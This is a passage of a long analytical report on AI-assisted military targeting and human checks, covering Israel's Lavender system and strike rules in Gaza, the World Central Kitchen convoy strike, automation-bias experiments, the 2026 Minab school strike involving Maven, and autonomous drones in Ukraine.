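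Abraham says in the +972 Magazine podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that he wants at least three sources for a claim that rests only on testimony. But the 20-second figure in the published article comes only from B., so it is better read as one officer's routine than as an army-wide average. The dates are also hard to reconcile, because the army reportedly approved the use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, but one officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. Abraham says in the podcast that the check of a target's sex remained the only one for many months.

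No outsider has been able to settle these points. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, warned in The National (2024) against quick conclusions because Israel had not given independent access to its systems. He added that if things were going wrong, the fault lay in the rules people had set. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) suggests that the tools could be a useful starting point if enough analysts did further work on each recommendation. At one hour per name, that work on 37,000 names would take 100 analysts 370 hours each, or more than six 60-hour weeks.

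### The order of 7 October

The evidence on civilian casualty thresholds is better. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, is based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials and a review of dozens of military records. More than 25 of those interviewed had helped vet, approve or strike targets. Most spoke anonymously, but the reporters verified the orders with officers who knew their contents, and the military acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement.

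| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Many strikes only if officers expected no civilian deaths; sometimes up to five, rarely ten or more |
| 7 October 2023 | Mid-ranking officers may risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike |
| 8 October | All strikes together may endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| 10 October | No daily limit |
| 5 November | Special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when attacking low-ranking militants who pose no imminent threat |
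| Late January 2024 | Special permission for nearly all strikes that endanger more than ten, except against the most senior Hamas commanders |

The order of 7 October raised the limit on expected civilian deaths for every strike, so officers no longer needed a senior commander's approval for strikes within it. Suppose an officer expects an attack on a junior militant to kill 15 civilians. Under a limit of five, the officer must take the case to a senior commander, who can refuse it, insist on a smaller bomb or tell the officer to wait until the man is alone. Under a limit of 20, the officer could approve 100 such strikes, with an expected toll of up to 1,500 deaths, without making any of the 100 requests that the lower limit would require.

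Having to ask for approval discourages casual requests, even if every request may be granted, as Donald Rumsfeld granted every reported one in 2003. Losing that restraint matters more when software can supply new targets faster than people can study them.

Israel used waivers in the same war. Strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians needed approval from senior generals or sometimes political leaders, who gave it for attacks on a handful of Hamas commanders. Senior commanders also had to authorise strikes near schools or health facilities, and regularly did so.

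Unlike a limit on single strikes, the short-lived daily limit of 500 expected deaths would have required someone to consider the total. Twenty-five strikes with 20 expected deaths each would have reached it. Military officials described the limit as a precaution, while Michael Schmitt, the law professor, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might instead read it as a quota. Both views are reasonable, but once the limit was removed, nothing in the published rules forced a review of the campaign's cumulative toll.

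The military justifies the change by the scale of the Hamas attack, the group's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians. A senior officer said that Israel's leaders believed they faced an existential threat. That belief helps explain an emergency order on the first day, but it explains less well why, for four weeks, the military accepted up to 20 civilian deaths for each rank-and-file fighter targeted at home with his family.

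The IDF says it assesses every strike individually. This is consistent with the order existing, since an officer can still weigh each case below the limit, but an officer whom +972 calls "A." said that in practice nobody did. A general permission to risk 20 deaths could plausibly weaken officers' judgement of individual cases.

The same order made "roof-knocks" optional, and officers said forces rarely used them afterwards. In 2014, Israel phoned the neighbours of Shaldan al-Najjar, an Islamic Jihad commander, to warn them and dropped a small warning projectile on his house before destroying it, and nobody died. On 10 October 2023, a one-ton bomb hit his siblings' home without warning and killed him and 20 members of his extended family, according to his brother. The monitoring group Airwars documented 136 strikes that month that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as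 in any comparable period it had recorded anywhere.

### Uneven verification

Before the war, Israeli officers had a "target bank" of people and places that analysts had already researched. Kingsley reports that the air force used up much of it within days. Five officers said superiors encouraged many officers to propose a certain number of targets every day.

At least eight officers said the amount of checking varied between units. In some, analysts confirmed a person as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. In others, according to three officers, an entry in Lavender was enough. The IDF denies that this was its policy and says superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Both accounts may be true, since some units under pressure may have taken a shortcut that the policy forbade. This would also explain much of the conflict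 between the IDF's description and B.'s.

The stricter units' use of recorded conversations was a more useful check than rereading the database entry, because a conversation can contradict the entry. Six officers told the Times that the databases sometimes contained outdated information, whereas the IDF says it regularly updates and verifies Lavender's data. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

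The estimate of how many civilians were in a building had similar weaknesses. Seventeen soldiers and officials said the routine method combined the building's pre-war population with the phone-based estimate of how many of the block's residents had left.

On 16 November 2023 a strike hit a house on the edge of Gaza City. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war, and relatives had since joined them. Two surviving brothers counted 52 people in the building and at least 42 dead. The neighbourhood was largely empty, so an estimate based on its occupancy would have put only a handful of people in the house. Phone service had failed across Gaza several hours earlier, so even a search for the residents' own phones might have found nobody. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel.

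Estimates also went out of date. Eight officers said hours often passed between the assessment and the strike. In mid-November, planners last checked the location of a money changer seven hours before the bomb fell. He had left by then, and the strike killed two women.

From November, senior US special operations officers warned their Israeli counterparts about the model's accuracy, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance. Little changed for at least several weeks, according to internal assessments. The Israeli military told The Washington Post that its AI tools had, if anything, reduced civilian harm, The Jerusalem Post reports. But 11 officers involved in choosing targets said the military rarely tried to count the civilians its strikes had killed, so its own reviews could hardly establish such a reduction.

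### The World Central Kitchen convoy

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones hit three cars belonging to the food charity World Central Kitchen (WCK) and killed seven aid workers. Nobody has reported that Lavender or the Gospel played a part. People watching drone video made the mistake, although other Israeli officers had detailed information about the charity's mission.

The fullest public account of the strikes on World Central Kitchen (WCK) staff is DFAT's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel’s Response* (2024). Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin wrote it for the Australian government after watching the unedited video and interviewing Israeli officers, though he had no power to compel evidence. WCK had sent the Israeli coordination office its planned route, vehicle details, and the names and photographs of its staff. Israel's Southern Command circulated this information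 in an annex several hours after the main order, but it never reached the brigade or the drone operators.

As the food trucks drove to a warehouse, a locally hired guard on one of them fired into the air. The brigade's fire support commander, a major, took this as a sign that Hamas had hijacked the convoy. The brigade asked the coordination office about the armed men. That office had no direct line to the convoy, so it eventually reached WCK's headquarters in the United States, which texted a worker at the warehouse. The worker replied that the guards had "fake guns". This exchange seems to have continued after the missiles struck.

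At the warehouse, the brigade asked for permission to attack the escort cars. Its superiors refused because the cars were too close to the aid trucks, and the division commander banned further strikes around humanitarian convoys that night. The guards then left in a different car. A drone followed it north for about three minutes and showed up to four gunmen getting out, but the brigade decided it had too little time to attack them. Meanwhile, a drone operator had mistaken an object in a WCK driver's hands for a gun.

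When the three WCK cars drove away from the trucks, brigade staff decided that the situation had changed and the cars had become valid targets. They struck the cars one after another between 23:09 and 23:13. Survivors of the first strike ran to the second car, and survivors of the second strike ran to the third. Binskin thinks one person probably died in the first car, two in the second and four in the third.

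Several safeguards could have prevented the deaths:

- The movement plan identified the charity's cars and staff, but the people choosing targets did not have it.
- The logos on the car roofs were invisible to the drone operators at night.
- The area required the division commander's approval for a strike, and he had just ruled out attacks near convoys.
- Procedures required a new identification before each further strike, and the brigade made none for the second and third cars.

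The brigade treated the veto at the warehouse as if it expired when the cars moved. A veto would be harder to evade if it stayed in force for the target until the officer who gave it lifted it. The rule on repeated identification was sound, and obeying it might have saved six of the seven people killed. It is also the rule people are most likely to skip when they are sure of the first identification and have two minutes before the next shot.

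Israel Hayom (2024) reports that IDF rules required several grounds for identifying a target as a threat, but a colonel approved the strikes because the major believed he had seen one armed person. It describes the footage as grainy, but Binskin found that the operators had a clearer picture and that editing and transmission had degraded the clip shown to diplomats. Better cameras might therefore have helped less than having the missing annex.

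Four days later, the IDF published *Conclusion of the Investigation Into the Incident* (2024), in which it admitted a serious violation of its procedures. It dismissed the major and the brigade's chief of staff and reprimanded three senior commanders. Binskin judged this response timely and broadly appropriate. He also wrote that he could not rule out that the charity had unknowingly hired guards with links to Hamas.

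The military announced in August 2026 that it would not open a criminal investigation, because the commanders' decisions raised no reasonable suspicion of a crime. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israel slammed for closing probe* (2026) reports the military's explanation that WCK had armed guards and had not coordinated the route, which led the military to conclude that Hamas had taken the supplies. The claim about the route conflicts with what the military's chief investigator told Binskin in 2024. He said the convoy had left its agreed route, but the military discovered this only later, so it played no part in the decision to fire.

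Britain, Australia and Canada called the decision "shameful", according to The Irish Times' *UK, Australia and Canada criticise Israel over Gaza aid convoy killings decision* (2026). WCK asked for an independent investigation and told The Canadian Press that the military had confused different events and shifted the blame (*Canada silent as Israel clears itself in death of aid workers*).

### Experiments on checking machine advice

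Interviews with officers cannot show how often human checks catch mistakes, because nobody knows the true status of everyone on a target list. In an experiment, the researcher knows the right answer and can see whether participants abandon it.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) had 558 people in two studies play the operator of an armed drone. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures with symbols marking enemies or civilians, then had to remember which symbol had gone with one of them. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their minds. Participants reversed their answer in most of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level of guessing. They could not look at the marked picture again, which makes deferring to a confident adviser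 more understandable, and an analyst who has only a name and a score is in much the same position.

Experience with AI also affects how people treat its advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore lead an analyst to trust AI too much.

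Adding a second reviewer may not help. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. The crews were as likely as the individuals to follow a wrong instruction from the computer when other instruments contradicted it. Training that warned participants about this error made it less common but did not help them notice events the computer had missed.

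Changing when people see the machine's advice is more promising. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 people a meal-planning task with an AI adviser that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it or request it. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best, which suggests an army under pressure would be tempted to switch them off.

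None of these volunteers had fought for days, lost friends or had a superior demanding more targets. Their mistakes killed nobody, and no enemy was trying to deceive them. Trained analysts may do better than the public, or worse if they are exhausted, so the percentages cannot be applied to Gaza. The experiments are more useful as evidence on how to design a check. For example, an analyst could listen to a suspect's calls and record a judgement before seeing Lavender's rating, and a second analyst could work from different intelligence without knowing the first one's answer.

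An army could also test its human checks by adding records of known civilians to the queue, with a block that prevents any strike on them. If analysts approved 45 of 50 such records, commanders would know that the checks were catching only one error in ten.

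## The Minab school strike, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, US forces attacked a Revolutionary Guard naval base in the southern Iranian town of Minab and hit the adjacent Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. The strike on the school killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that once belonged to the base, and the US target record still described it as a military site.

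The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. The public account comes mainly from officials who spoke anonymously to CNN, Bloomberg and The New York Times, along with satellite images and a United Nations fact-finding mission. The officials broadly agree on how the mistake happened, but some may have reason to blame senior commanders, the software or the staff cuts instead of their own offices.

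### The site and its record

In 2013 the school and the base were in the same compound, according to satellite images described by Straight Arrow News. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Bloomberg's investigation, republished by the Los Angeles Times, describes later images with unmistakable signs of a playground. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* adds that a nearby clinic was also walled off from the base a few years later.

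| Date | At the site | In the US files |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | School and base share one compound | The site is classified as military |
| 2016 | A fence and a separate entrance divide them | No correction |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and play markings are visible from above | No correction |
| 2019 | The school operates openly | An analyst notes the changes in a system that does not feed the target database |
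| 2022–2024 | A wall separates the clinic from the base | No correction |
| December 2025 | Images show dozens of people, apparently children, in the yard | No correction |
| Late February 2026 | The school is still open | Staff load the record into the Maven targeting software, and senior commanders approve targets with outdated records |
| 28 February 2026 | Pupils are at school | US forces launch the missiles |

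The record was probably accurate when analysts first wrote it. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays CNN's finding that the data on the base was more than ten years old. The data therefore predates March 2016, when the fence was new or unfinished.

The 2019 note could have led to a correction, but it never reached the commanders. As in the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, somebody in the US government had useful information but no reliable way to get it to the planners. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the main target database.

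A letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asks why officials ignored the analyst's concerns, and describes them as a warning that the site should come off the target list. Bloomberg reports only that the analyst logged remarks about changes to the site, which is different from telling a commander that the building is a school.

Both Kaine and The Decoder report that staff reviewed the site again, perhaps several times, without correcting the entry. A review date can therefore give false reassurance, because a record checked last year can still be ten years out of date if the reviewer only confirmed the existing entry.

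It is unclear what the reviewers could see. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the planners' imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, after the fence and the pitch had appeared. But *US Democratic senators demand Pentagon release investigation into deadly Iran school strike* (Güldoğan, 2026) quotes senators referring to reports that the images did not show a school. Former officials, cited in Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike*, said analysts overlooked small but important changes in the images.

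These accounts are compatible if the pictures showed a wall and a football pitch that nobody recognised as part of a school. Military bases also have walls and pitches, so an analyst expecting a base could easily have missed their significance. This is an inference, and the Pentagon would have to release the images to settle it.

### Missiles and casualties

Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10:45 a.m. on a Saturday, the start of Iran's working week. Newswav's satellite evidence shows at least six precise hits inside the naval compound and a seventh that appears to have struck the school directly. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the school building was on a US target list, so the missile probably hit its intended target.

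Reports differ on how many missiles hit the school:

- Military Times' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026) mentions one Tomahawk, a long-range cruise missile.
- Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawks struck the building and its grounds.
- Baykan Atalay (2026), in *CNN*, an article for Turkey's Anadolu Agency, says the school was hit twice, 40 minutes apart.

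The first two versions may describe the same event, if one missile hit the building and the other landed in the grounds. The 40-minute interval would matter more, because parents and rescuers could have arrived between the hits. Commanders could also have cancelled the second missile, but only if somebody had recognised the mistake after the first.

The death tolls also differ. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, a July CNN report by Cohen, gives the state media's count. *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, a Bulgarian article on CNN's earlier investigation, gives the local prosecutor's lower figure.

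| Who gave the figure | Total killed | Children | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | Cohen |
| Iranian health officials | More than 165 | Most of the dead were under 12 | ProPublica |
| Local prosecutor | 156 | 120 | *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца* |
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 | Los Angeles Times |

Amnesty International also uses 156. Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب* quotes a breakdown by the Republican congressman Thomas Massie that adds up to the same total: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents who were trying to get their children out, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. The lower total is easier to check because it accounts for each death, although it still depends largely on Iranian information. Amnesty has asked Iran to let independent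 monitors in.

### The warnings in MIDB and MARS

The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which stores target records, dates from the 1980s, and analysts enter much of its data by hand. The Pentagon is replacing it with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which uses AI and entered service earlier in 2026. The Bulgarian article reports that both were in use before the strike, but the transition was years late and the authoritative target data still came from MIDB.

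On 7 July, CNN reported that both databases had carried warnings about old Iranian records. Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'* quotes CNN as saying the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had gone ahead anyway, and two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason.

None of the accounts mentions a warning that this building had become a school. They describe warnings about Iranian records generally, or about some of them. The Minab record probably carried the general warning, because its data was more than ten years old. CNN's sources also said that bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the strike, which would make little sense if the Minab record had not been flagged. But nobody has published the record, so this remains an inference.

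According to the Bulgarian article, a site with such a warning could go on the strike list only with a senior officer's approval. CNN's sources said "senior commanders" decided to waive the warning, but no name or rank was published. The New York Times (2026) reported that officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The approval therefore probably came from within that command, though this is not established.

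It is also unknown whether an officer approved the Minab record individually or as part of a batch. An officer approving one site might ask for a recent photograph, while one approving several hundred at once accepts some level of error across the batch and may never look at any of the buildings.

The warnings led analysts to update some target records before the war. They concentrated on the highest-priority targets, mainly mobile ones and those that most threatened US forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. They had mostly finished updating these records when the bombing began. Fixed sites had lower priority because they do not move, and many of their records remained out of date.

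This order makes sense for finding targets, since an old location for a missile launcher is useless, but less sense for protecting civilians, because a building's use can change while its location stays the same. Fixed sites could also best wait for another check. Central Command had a reason to attack the naval base early, to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, but that reason was weaker for a building that analysts had not checked recently.

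Under the 2016 standards described earlier, a vetting session should cover about 20 targets and can take 48 hours when expedited. At that rate, fully checking 1,000 targets would have taken 50 sessions, or 100 days if a single panel held them one after another.

Analysts might have been able to do a simpler check by comparing each outdated record with a new satellite image and a public map. To use invented figures, if 500 fixed sites had outdated records and each took an hour to check, 25 analysts could finish in two ten-hour days. Such a check would miss many changes inside buildings, but it would have had a good chance of finding a school with a playground.

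### Maven's role

The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders choose targets and coordinate operations. Before the attack, the Minab site was entered into Maven under its old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Maven then recommended it as a target for the first day, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation.

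Those officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. They had struck 13,000 by the one-month mark, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is about 430 a day, less than half the first day's pace.

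Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but Bloomberg could not establish why. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had failed. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. They added that users of such software often come to expect things the contract does not promise.

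Palantir's reply may be a good answer on contractual responsibility, but it leaves a safety problem. Staff who wrongly believe that software has checked the age of a record have less reason to check it themselves. An on-screen notice saying "age of intelligence not checked" would at least have corrected the misunderstanding.

This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. If the databases already carried warnings, it is odd that staff were waiting for Maven to provide them. Perhaps the warnings did not appear in Maven, or staff saw them but assumed the software had dealt with them. Aydogan reports that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's "target-development platform" but does not specify whether this was Maven. The remedy would be a software change if the warnings were hidden, or stricter approval rules if commanders saw and bypassed them.

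Commentators disagree about how much AI is to blame. The former officials Newser cites blame people throughout the targeting process, not an algorithm. Lawfare likewise argues that the main problem was the Pentagon's flawed process for choosing targets, although it warns that AI can magnify old errors.

A RUSI commentary puts more weight on speed, arguing that the faster process removed the time in which someone would have had to check how old the data was. It contrasts the Iran campaign with Midnight Hammer, the 2025 US attack on Iranian nuclear sites, for which planners confirmed each pairing of weapon and target in advance. The commentary acknowledges that Midnight Hammer was easier because it involved only a few sites, which had been watched for years.

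The speed argument explains part of the failure, but CNN's account suggests that a checkpoint still existed. A senior officer had to approve records that needed re-vetting, and one did. Speed seems to have mattered mainly by pressuring people to waive the check. The wrong entry also predated the campaign by years, so slower planners who trusted it could have made the same mistake.

No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site either. Officials blamed both the staff cuts and a decision not to involve the remaining team in planning. They were unsure whether a review would have exposed the mistake. It seems likely, because the specialists' work included mapping civilian life around a target and the school operated openly.

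After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and reasons to reject a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies, but nobody has published how many errors it misses or how many false alarms it raises.

It would be useful to test the tool on the Minab file as it stood on 27 February. The tool should flag the age of the record, but it could find the analyst's note only if somebody had connected it to the system that held the note. There is also a risk that staff will rely on the new tool as they relied on a check that Maven was not making.

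### Would the four safeguards have caught the error?

The target file is still secret, so the answers below are inferences from the reported facts.

A proper re-vetting before the attack would probably have caught the mistake, since recent images showed children in the yard. Earlier reviews had left the entry unchanged, so a proper one would have required the reviewer to consult a recent image and a source outside the target database, and to ask what the building was currently used for.

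If the 90-day limit on the age of images used to estimate civilian harm still applied in 2026, it offered another chance to catch a mistake. An image from 2019 would have been about 28 times as old as the limit allowed, though analysts could still have used it if they told the commander.

There is no sign that Maven attacked the school without human approval. If the analysts, lawyers, commanders and launch crew all relied on the same database entry, adding another person would have done little to prevent the strike. A Tomahawk crew normally fires from far away and cannot see the target. Human control would have helped only if somebody had looked at recent evidence of the building's use and had the power to stop the strike. No public account shows whether the United States had live video of the site that morning.

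A warning to everyone near the base might have saved the children even though the planners did not know the school was there. But it would have deprived US forces of surprise at the start of the war, and US doctrine accepts preserving surprise as a reason not to warn. Because Iran's internet blackout began that day, the warning would have had to go out by radio or telephone.

Because the target was fixed, the planners could also have waited until evening, when the school would probably have been empty. They could have done this without telling anyone about the attack. The military drawback would have been leaving that part of the base intact for several more hours. With no school on record, however, the planners had no particular reason to consider waiting.

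A senior officer had to approve the use of old records, but this limit on waivers did not stop the strike. The limit would have been stronger if the officer had needed to sign for each site separately and record why the strike there could not wait.

The limits on expected civilian deaths probably offered no protection, because the estimate would have left out the pupils. It is unclear whether the school was on the no-strike list. If it was, somebody failed to check the target list against it or ignored the result.

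### Negligence, recklessness and the US position

In September 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The mission said this failure "went beyond negligence", according to the Los Angeles Times. The investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike and another US attack on the same day were war crimes. Mehr News Agency identifies the second target as a sports complex.

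"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the finding does not establish any individual's guilt. The Pentagon declined to comment on it.

Broadly, a negligent commander fails to notice a risk that a careful one would have seen, while a reckless commander knows about a serious risk and takes it anyway. CNN's report therefore matters to the legal case. The failure looks like negligence if commanders never saw the warnings, but the argument for recklessness is much stronger if they saw them and approved the targets to save time.

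The difficulty is that they may have known only about a general risk. Suppose a commander approves 500 outdated records, and one in 100 such sites has become civilian. The commander should expect five mistaken targets. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 500 sites is civilian is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

In this invented example, the chance that any single site is civilian is only 1%. A defence lawyer would emphasise that figure, because the law normally judges each attack separately. A prosecutor would argue that the commander knew the list almost certainly contained civilian sites and declined to find out which ones. The prosecutor's argument seems stronger when checking takes little effort and the target can wait.

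Critics have mostly focused on the failure to verify the target. Human Rights Watch said in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Amnesty International called the attack unlawful. The law professor Adil Haque, quoted by Common Dreams, called the decision to proceed with such old data "inexcusable".

An attack can break the duty to take precautions without being a war crime, as Bo argued in the analysis discussed in the first section. Lawyers disagree about whether the crime of attacking civilians requires intent to hit them or only recklessness. After the Kunduz hospital strike, US Central Command took the narrower view that the term "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts. On that view, even a very careless mistake at Minab would not be a war crime.

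The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. A White House official told CNN that the United States "does not target civilians". The statement does not address the main criticism, that US forces failed to find out that the people in the building were civilians.

According to Baykan Atalay, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the school was on an active Revolutionary Guard missile base. Even if that is true, being on a base does not make a school a target, and planners attacking the base would have had to take the children into account. Iran also has a duty to keep civilians away from military sites where it can, and Amnesty has called on it to do so. Iran's failure to do this would not remove the US duty to check.

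President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was uncertain who was responsible, and later promised to accept the Pentagon's findings, according to Hürriyet Daily News. In June he said "nobody did that on purpose". In July he told Fox News that old intelligence or a US mistake might explain the strike, but also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments might be AI-generated.

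### The unpublished investigation

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, the standard review of what a strike hit and what it achieved. Both stages pointed to a US strike on the school.

The third stage is a deeper review of all available intelligence, which the Defense Intelligence Agency usually carries out. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this review by early July. One source accused the Pentagon of "damage control". A US official replied that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, had replaced the third stage.

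The official's explanation has some merit, because the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied the outdated data and would have been reviewing its own work. But one of CNN's sources said both reviews could have run at the same time. Central Command also shared what investigators had learned from interviews with only a handful of officers while US forces were still attacking Iran. That is hard to justify on safety grounds, since other commanders could have been using equally old records.

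The general submitted the findings to Central Command in April. The US official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of the military. In May, Representative Adam Smith asked Cooper why the United States had not acknowledged the mistake, when it had quickly done so in earlier cases. Cooper promised transparency but did not release the report.

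Congress has since tried several ways to obtain it:

- In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18–9 for a defence bill that would limit Hegseth to 25% of his travel funds until he submits the unredacted investigation. AP's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) says that senators from both parties supported the condition. It was not in the House committee's bill, according to Hindustan Times' *Why are senators threatening Pete Hegseth's budget?*.
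- On 13 July, 25 senators demanded the full findings and a public version by 20 July. Reuters' *Probe of Iran school strike release demanded* (2026) records the Pentagon's reply that the investigation was ongoing.
- Kaine asked for answers by 14 August on how analysts can report doubts about a target and what happens when they do.

The letters could not legally force the report's release. On 15 October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold it until after the midterm elections.

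The Democrats won both houses of Congress in those elections on 3 November. AFP's *Democrats set sights on Hegseth as Iran war fuels post-election pressure* quotes Smith as saying that vigorous oversight of the Pentagon would be the House Armed Services Committee's top priority. The new majorities take office in January 2027 and will then control the committees that can issue subpoenas. Massie introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth in November, citing the Minab strike.

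The Pentagon does not appear to have published the Minab report by early December 2026. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* covers a separate investigation into an attack that killed six US soldiers in Kuwait the day after the Minab strike. The Army briefed families on that investigation in mid-November.

Congress also does not appear to have compelled the release of the findings. The travel-fund condition would have legal force only if it remained in the final defence bill, and there is no clear reporting that it has. Even then, Hegseth could keep the findings secret by giving up three-quarters of his travel budget. If he complied, the armed services committees would receive the full report, but the public might still not see it.

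## Autonomous drones and the rules under negotiation, 2024–2026

At Minab, people approved a target and the missiles flew to it. Some drones used in Ukraine leave part of that decision to onboard software, largely because of jamming. In September 2026, governments in Geneva agreed on limits for such weapons, but in November they left open whether these should be legally binding.

### Why jamming removes the veto

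The pilot of an ordinary attack drone watches its video over a radio link, picks a target and can turn the drone away until the last moment. A jammer blocks the link, often close to the target, where the defenders have put their equipment. The pilot can then no longer control the drone or call off the attack.

Engineers first responded to jamming with software that takes over the final approach. A pilot still had to confirm the target, and the software flew only the last few hundred metres, according to Antena 3's *Minicomputere fabricate de Nvidia alimentează dronele cu inteligență artificială ale Moscovei*. Some drones also navigate by camera, because jammers can block satellite signals too. The Russian V2U compares its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, according to IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. The newest designs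 add software that recognises types of object and chooses a target.

| Type of guidance | Who chooses the object to hit | Last chance for a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with a radio link | The pilot | Impact, if the link holds |
| Automatic final approach | The pilot | A few hundred metres before impact, if jamming then cuts the link |
| Camera navigation to a fixed point, no link | A planner | Launch |
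| On-board target selection, no link | Software, from a list of object types | Launch |

If jamming cuts the link to a drone flying at 100 km/h when it is 300 metres from its target, nobody can stop the attack during the last 11 seconds. If the drone instead flies 30 kilometres at that speed without a link, nobody can stop it for 18 minutes, which is long enough for a bus to pull up beside the target.

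The former CIA director David Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan argue, in a Foreign Affairs article quoted by La Tercera's *Guerra autónoma*, that no commander in this war can count on continuous human control. That is a fair description of the front, but it does not mean software has to choose the target. Outlook India (2026) points out that a drone can navigate without human guidance while an operator still chooses the target. A planner can select a fixed building before launch. Both armies also steer some drones through fibre-optic cables, which radio jammers cannot block but which limit the drones' range. On-board target selection is most useful against moving targets or for hitting a vulnerable part of a larger site.

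Russia and Ukraine have both tried autonomous attack drones. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, and that Russia has used the V2U drone in combat since February 2025. Ukraine has also tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov.

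### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. The claim that the drone was autonomous comes from a New York Times investigation, which included interviews with Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators.

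These experts believe that operators programmed the drone to fly to this station and loaded terrain images to keep it on course. Near the station, its software was to look for objects it had learned to recognise, and it most likely picked the propane tanks. Before reaching them, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware.

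The evidence for autonomy, as set out in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), is uneven.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna, and no radio signals from a group of about six drones | Nobody was steering by radio | The drone may have been flying to a fixed point |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer | The drone could process images on board | The same computer can be used only for navigation |
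| Stored terrain images | The drone could navigate by camera | Who or what chose the final target |
| Unencrypted code listing the kinds of object to attack | The software could choose a target | Whether it had chosen one before the crash |

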